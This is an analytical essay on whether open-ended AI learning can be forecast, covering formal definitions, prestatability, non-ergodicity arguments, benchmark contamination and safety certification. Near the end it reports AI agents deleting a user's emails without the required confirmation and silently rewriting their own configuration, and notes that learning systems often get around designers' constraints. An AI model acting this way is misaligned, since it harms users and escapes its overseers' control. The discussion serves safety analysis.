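If a system is open-ended, an observer who stops learning at time $t$ will always face some later product that is harder to predict, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given product. Static on an untuned television fails both conditions, because each frame is as unpredictable as the last and watching doesn't help. A clock fails the first, because anyone who understands it can predict all its future readings equally well.

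Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. If its products become too complicated for people to learn from, it stops being open-ended for them, though it might still be for a more capable observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that the definition becomes objective once researchers fix the observer, so they can prove theorems about it and run experiments. They suggest using human raters or language models as observers, but leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree.

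The inequalities put errors in order without saying how large they are. Take the two rooms joined by a door, and suppose the learner changes rooms with probability 0.1 at each step. The observer knows this and guesses that the learner will be wherever it is now:

| Steps ahead | Chance that the guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 20 | 49% |

The error keeps rising towards 50% without reaching it, and a more recent sighting always improves the guess. Both conditions therefore hold, even though the learner visits only two rooms. At any time, the observer can predict the next step with 90% accuracy, and can also predict that the learner will spend about half its time in each room.

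Open-endedness in this sense therefore allows good short-range forecasts and good long-range forecasts of averages, but a forecaster should keep updating them. Forecasts may also stay useful for less calendar time if the learner speeds up. If a learner goes from one step a month to ten, a forecast that was good for five months is now good for about two weeks.

### A definition based on new goals

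Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for an observer if it only meets one condition: after any point in time, it will produce another item that the observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different items, so the two rooms don't qualify. An agent's learning problem is open-ended if its goals come from such a process.

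The goals can be easy to predict. One of the paper's examples is an agent that must count to ever higher numbers. Anyone can state its millionth goal in advance, so open-endedness in this sense puts no limit on forecasting.

Sigaud and colleagues consider such cases trivial. They distinguish first-order problems, in which every goal comes from the same goal space, from second-order problems, in which new goal spaces keep appearing. A robot that must reach higher and higher speeds has a first-order problem. If it also had to take up drawing, then cooking, then activities nobody had yet thought of, its problem would be second-order and much harder to forecast.

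No finite record can prove that a learner meets either definition, since both concern unlimited time. Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting an agent's new goals and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it approaches a constant. These two cases may look alike early on. Suppose a learner has 1,000 skills within reach and at each step gains 0.1% of those it still lacks. After 50 steps it has about 49 skills, while a learner that gains one skill per step forever has 50.

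### Possibilities that nobody can list

Stuart Kauffman, the biologist behind the theory of the adjacent possible, argues that evolution is harder to forecast than any game of chance. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) explains that before we roll a die, we can't predict the result but we can list the six possibilities. In Kauffman's view, evolution is *unprestatable*, meaning that nobody can list the possibilities beforehand. Whether a feature is useful depends on the organism, its surroundings and what it can do, and new uses appear as these change. We can tell which features mattered only after selection has acted.

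Skills can be like this too. A list of useful office skills from 1970 would not have included repairing a web page. The people who wrote it had no concept of a web page, so they would not have considered the skill at all, even as an unlikely one.

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI systems are "to some extent, unpredictable but not unprestatable". They contrast these systems with the evolution of the biosphere and some human art, where the space of possibilities itself changes unpredictably.

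One reason to agree is that a language model writes with a finite vocabulary, so somebody could in principle list every text that fits in its context window before training begins, including everything the model will ever write there. But the list would also include every poem a person could write with the same vocabulary and length, so being listable in this way doesn't set machines apart from poets. The list also wouldn't show which texts are working programs or valid proofs, and what a program can do depends on the computers and software that exist when somebody runs it. Present AI's texts could therefore be prestatable even if its skills, which a forecaster needs to know about, are not.

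Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, see more potential for novelty. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Large parallel systems perform such operations in an arbitrary order, and a neural network can amplify the differences until they change its output. Karelin and colleagues propose that this unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for genuine novelty. But the set of texts the model could write stays the same, so the differences make its output harder to predict without making it unprestatable.

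An earlier paper makes a stronger claim. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can list in advance all the uses organisms might find for things around them. They infer that algorithms cannot deal with such uses and that current AI research, which relies on algorithms, cannot produce "true AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

The inference from "nobody can list the cases" to "no algorithm can handle them" is doubtful, because an algorithm can often handle cases that nobody has listed. A program can test whether a number is prime without a list of primes. MAGELLAN could estimate success at goals it had not practised, though its designers had specified the families those goals belonged to.

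### Two kinds of prestatability

Palessandro makes Kauffman's idea precise by separating the full state of a system from the descriptions people use for it. The full state of a gas includes the position of every molecule, and a vast number of full states share the same temperature. A skill test similarly sorts all the possible settings of a network into those that pass and those that fail.

A system is *formally prestatable* if someone can specify in advance a vocabulary of basic distinctions that can express every description that might be needed, using finitely many distinctions for each. The system is *dynamically prestatable* if an algorithm can also determine, for any distinction in the vocabulary, whether that distinction will ever matter.

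Palessandro proves that finite systems with known, deterministic rules always have both properties. There are only finitely many ways to group their states, although the number rises very fast. Two on-off switches have four states, which we can group in 15 ways. Three switches allow 4,140 groupings, and four allow about 10.5 billion. A finite system must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so we could in principle run it until then and note every distinction that mattered.

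Palessandro acknowledges that in practice this may take more time, memory or energy than anyone has. A network with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 24 billion possible settings, so knowing that it must eventually repeat itself doesn't help a forecaster.

Infinite systems can lack both properties. With infinitely many switches, there are more ways to group the states than any vocabulary can express. Palessandro warns against making too much of this, because most of these groupings correspond to nothing of physical interest. To show that dynamical prestatability can fail separately, Palessandro constructs a system whose vocabulary is completely known:

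1. The system has an endless row of hidden switches, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their settings never change.
2. At each step, a controller either copies one of these switches to a visible display or sets the display to zero. An observer who wants to predict the display needs to know switch $n$ only if the controller is going to copy it.
3. The controller also works through an endless list of computer programs, giving program $n$ the number $n$ as its input. It runs each program a little at a time, so that every program gets its turn.
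4. When program $n$ finishes, the controller copies switch $n$.

Switch $n$ therefore matters at some time if and only if program $n$ eventually halts. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts (the halting problem is undecidable), so none can determine for every switch whether it will ever matter. If the controller instead copied the switches in numerical order, the question would be trivial, because every switch would eventually be copied.

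This result weakens the 2022 argument by Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, which distinguishes organisms from algorithms by the impossibility of listing future uses. Palessandro's system is dynamically unprestatable, yet it is an algorithm whose state anyone can calculate at any given step.

The result doesn't confirm Kauffman's view of evolution either. Palessandro assumes a complete list of candidate variables from the start, whereas Kauffman argues that evolution has no such list. The controller was also built to make a variable's relevance depend on whether a program halts. Physicists have found similar undecidability in other idealised infinite systems, but this is no particular reason to think that a real neural network's skills depend on whether programs halt.

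### Undecidability and a five-year forecast

Undecidability arises here only because the question has no deadline. To find out whether switch $n$ will matter in the next million steps, we can run the system for a million steps. If a switch is ever going to matter, a long enough run will show it, but no algorithm can always establish that a switch will never matter. Undecidability is therefore more of a problem for the claim that a learner will never acquire a dangerous skill than for the claim that it won't acquire one by 2031.

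The result concerns methods that must be right about every program. Many individual programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints a word and stops. The result also doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. Suppose that 1,000 similar programs were still running after a million steps, and 30 of them finished in the next million. Then 3% is a reasonable forecast of the chance that another program of the same kind, still running after a million steps, will finish in the next million.

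A more practical difficulty is that a forecast may take as long as the events it predicts. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can use far fewer than $T$ steps to determine whether a program will halt within $T$ steps. Particular programs may have shortcuts, but without one, a five-year forecast on equally fast hardware takes five years. Faster hardware would help with a closed system. But a real learner also depends on future data, users and decisions by its developers, which a forecaster would not have in advance even if every question about the learner were decidable.

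*On Controllability of AI* (2020) reaches a similar limit with a different argument. It includes a short proof that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. If they could, they could make the same decisions themselves, which would make them as smart as the superintelligence and contradict the definition.

At most, this limits what people can predict unaided. Someone with an exact copy of the system could predict its decisions by running the copy with the same inputs, even if they couldn't work out those decisions themselves. The proof also concerns individual decisions rather than results. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) acknowledges that we may be able to predict an overall outcome with some confidence but not every step towards it. For example, a weak chess player can safely predict that a champion will win without being able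 to predict the champion's moves.

### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that machines can never match general human intelligence. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living organism in a changing natural and social environment. The contexts it has to deal with keep changing, and it has no stable set of possible states.
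2. Machine learning generalises from examples. The theory guarantees good performance only if the examples come from the same fixed distribution as the cases the system meets later.
3. Human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour can represent what comes next.
4. Nobody can therefore obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and a computer can only run the models it has.

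Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical objections, one of which rests on a theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They reply that the theorem assumes a fixed function and shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

The other objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this would require the starting state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the laws governing them and everything around them that affects the brain. Nobody can measure all that. Their replies are good and show that neither objection proves general machine intelligence is possible. But they claim to have shown that it is impossible, which requires a much stronger argument.

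### Distribution shift is a different problem

The third step is the weak point. Landgrebe and Smith's formula represents non-ergodicity as the presence of later cases that the training distribution doesn't cover. That is distribution shift, which can occur without non-ergodicity, and vice versa.

Non-ergodicity is different from distribution shift. When a camera trained to recognise cars by day is used at night, the distribution shifts, even if the traffic repeats the same ergodic pattern forever. Pólya's urn is non-ergodic, but if we train a network on complete records from many urns and then give it a new one, there is no shift, because the new urn follows the same rule. The network could learn to forecast the new urn's long-run share of red from its early draws, as one can with Bayes' rule.

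Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this. They discuss the coin-toss gamble, in which wealth grows on average but shrinks in most runs, and say that real complex systems lack the regularity of such a simple example. If so, the argument depends on whether complex systems have patterns that a machine can use, and calling these systems non-ergodic doesn't answer that question.

One of their examples suggests that some do. They describe the molecules in a bottle of water at rest as ergodic and say that heating the bottle makes them non-ergodic. But we can predict roughly when the water will boil without knowing where any single molecule is.

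Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems can work, and give the syntax of language models as an example. They argue that general intelligence requires the whole system, since intoxication and brain disease impair behaviour even when they disrupt only part of the brain. This shows that a brain works badly when part of it is disrupted, but not that another system would have to reproduce every process in the brain to have the same abilities.

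Learning theory provides no guarantees when the distribution shifts, but a system may still do well. The models in *Composition-RL*, for example, solved most chains of three problems after training only on pairs.

The argument also seems to apply to people, who learn from a limited past in the same changing environment. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say the human brain can do this. So a limited past and a non-ergodic world don't make intelligence impossible. Something about brains must account for the difference between them and machines, and Landgrebe and Smith, as materialists, hold that it is physical. To make their case, they must show that nobody could ever model it, and non-ergodicity doesn't show this. If language models were themselves non-ergodic, as Marín claims, non-ergodicity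 could not even distinguish brains from machines.

### What new tests show

Many people regard rising benchmark scores as the best reply to arguments of this kind, but Landgrebe and Smith answer that the benchmarks are unreliable. Besides the faults in SWE-bench Verified, they cite researchers who hid one wrong option in multiple-choice tests and found that some commercial models could guess it. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the tests in training.

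Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a programming test that uses code that is not public. Leading models scored about 23% when it was released in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer tasks were deliberately longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the gap. They accept that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent.

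They do make the testable prediction that if researchers keep tests out of training data and continually renew them, machines will be unable to handle token sequences absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false. LeDoux's network correctly answered almost all the sums that were not in its training data. Language models also constantly process new sequences, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens.

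The prediction is more plausible if it refers to unfamiliar kinds of task. Some abilities kept improving exponentially on the longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's November update, which is evidence against a general failure on new tests. The models' weakness at tasks that require judgment is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but it doesn't show that models will always be weak at them.

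Open problems are a stricter test because no known solution could have leaked into the training data. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write programs and found a new method for packing items into bins after about a million iterations. A trained system can therefore find solutions that aren't in its data, at least when a program can check each attempt. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects more cases in which learning systems found solutions that surprised the researchers who built them. These cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they show that such discoveries happen but not how often.

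### What unpredictability implies for safety

Sheth and colleagues argue that researchers must address the risks of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it. The novelty condition implies that someone who assesses a system today will find some of its later products harder to predict than its earlier ones. A system that makes scientific discoveries might make only harmless ones at first, then make one that helps somebody create a dangerous pathogen. A safety assessment could therefore go out of date as the system develops.

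However, some properties of a product can be certain even when the product itself is unpredictable. Suppose a walker takes one step left or right at random each second. Their position gets harder to predict the further ahead we look, but after an even number of steps they are always an even number of steps from the start. Safety might be such a property. If a discovery system can't order materials or operate a laboratory, it can't make a pathogen itself, whatever it discovers. Sheth and colleagues recommend such limits on real-world actions while methods of oversight improve.

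These limits are only as reliable as the barriers behind them. Arithmetic guarantees the fact about the walker, but a software barrier may have bugs, and *AI Finds A Way* warns that learning systems often get around their designers' constraints. Isolation also would not stop a person from reading about a dangerous discovery and acting on it.

Sheth and colleagues also express the expiry of a safety assessment mathematically. Let $R_t(A_s)$ be the harm expected from the product at time $s$, as estimated at time $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the greatest acceptable value. They say that certification fails if, for some $t<s<u$,

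$$R_t(A_s)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_u)>\varepsilon.$$

Both estimates use the knowledge available at time $t$. The assessor can therefore already tell that the later product is too risky, and could put an expiry date on the certificate. It is worse if the later product looks acceptable now and the estimate rises only when more is known:

$$R_t(A_u)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad R_{t'}(A_u)>\varepsilon\quad\text{for some } t<t'<u.$$

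If the estimates are well calibrated, they won't rise on average, but a few may rise a lot. Suppose 100 copies of a system each start with an estimated 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. Later evidence might reduce the estimate to zero for 99 of them and raise it to 50% for the other. The original figure was correct as an average, but someone would have to keep reassessing each copy to find the high-risk one.

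Two reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent program, show the difference between a failure of control and a failure of prediction. In one, an agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory system discarded an instruction to ask first. A confirmation step outside the agent's control could have prevented this without anyone predicting it. In the other, an agent set up a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An assessment made before the change would no longer have described the agent. Sheth and colleagues present such agents as precursors of open-ended systems, not full examples.

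Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperation without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a less constrained one. Others point out that open-ended methods can improve safety by generating varied attacks to test a model with. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but say the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict.

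Their reply to a third objection, that safety constraints may be ineffective or hold back useful research, is less convincing. They say they don't want to constrain development broadly, but elsewhere that the risks must be addressed "before further development". If some products really are unforeseeable, nobody can identify all the risks beforehand, and a strict version of that requirement would stop development. A developer could instead limit what the system can do, monitor each copy, and repeat the assessment whenever the system gains a set number of new skills or changes its own instructions.
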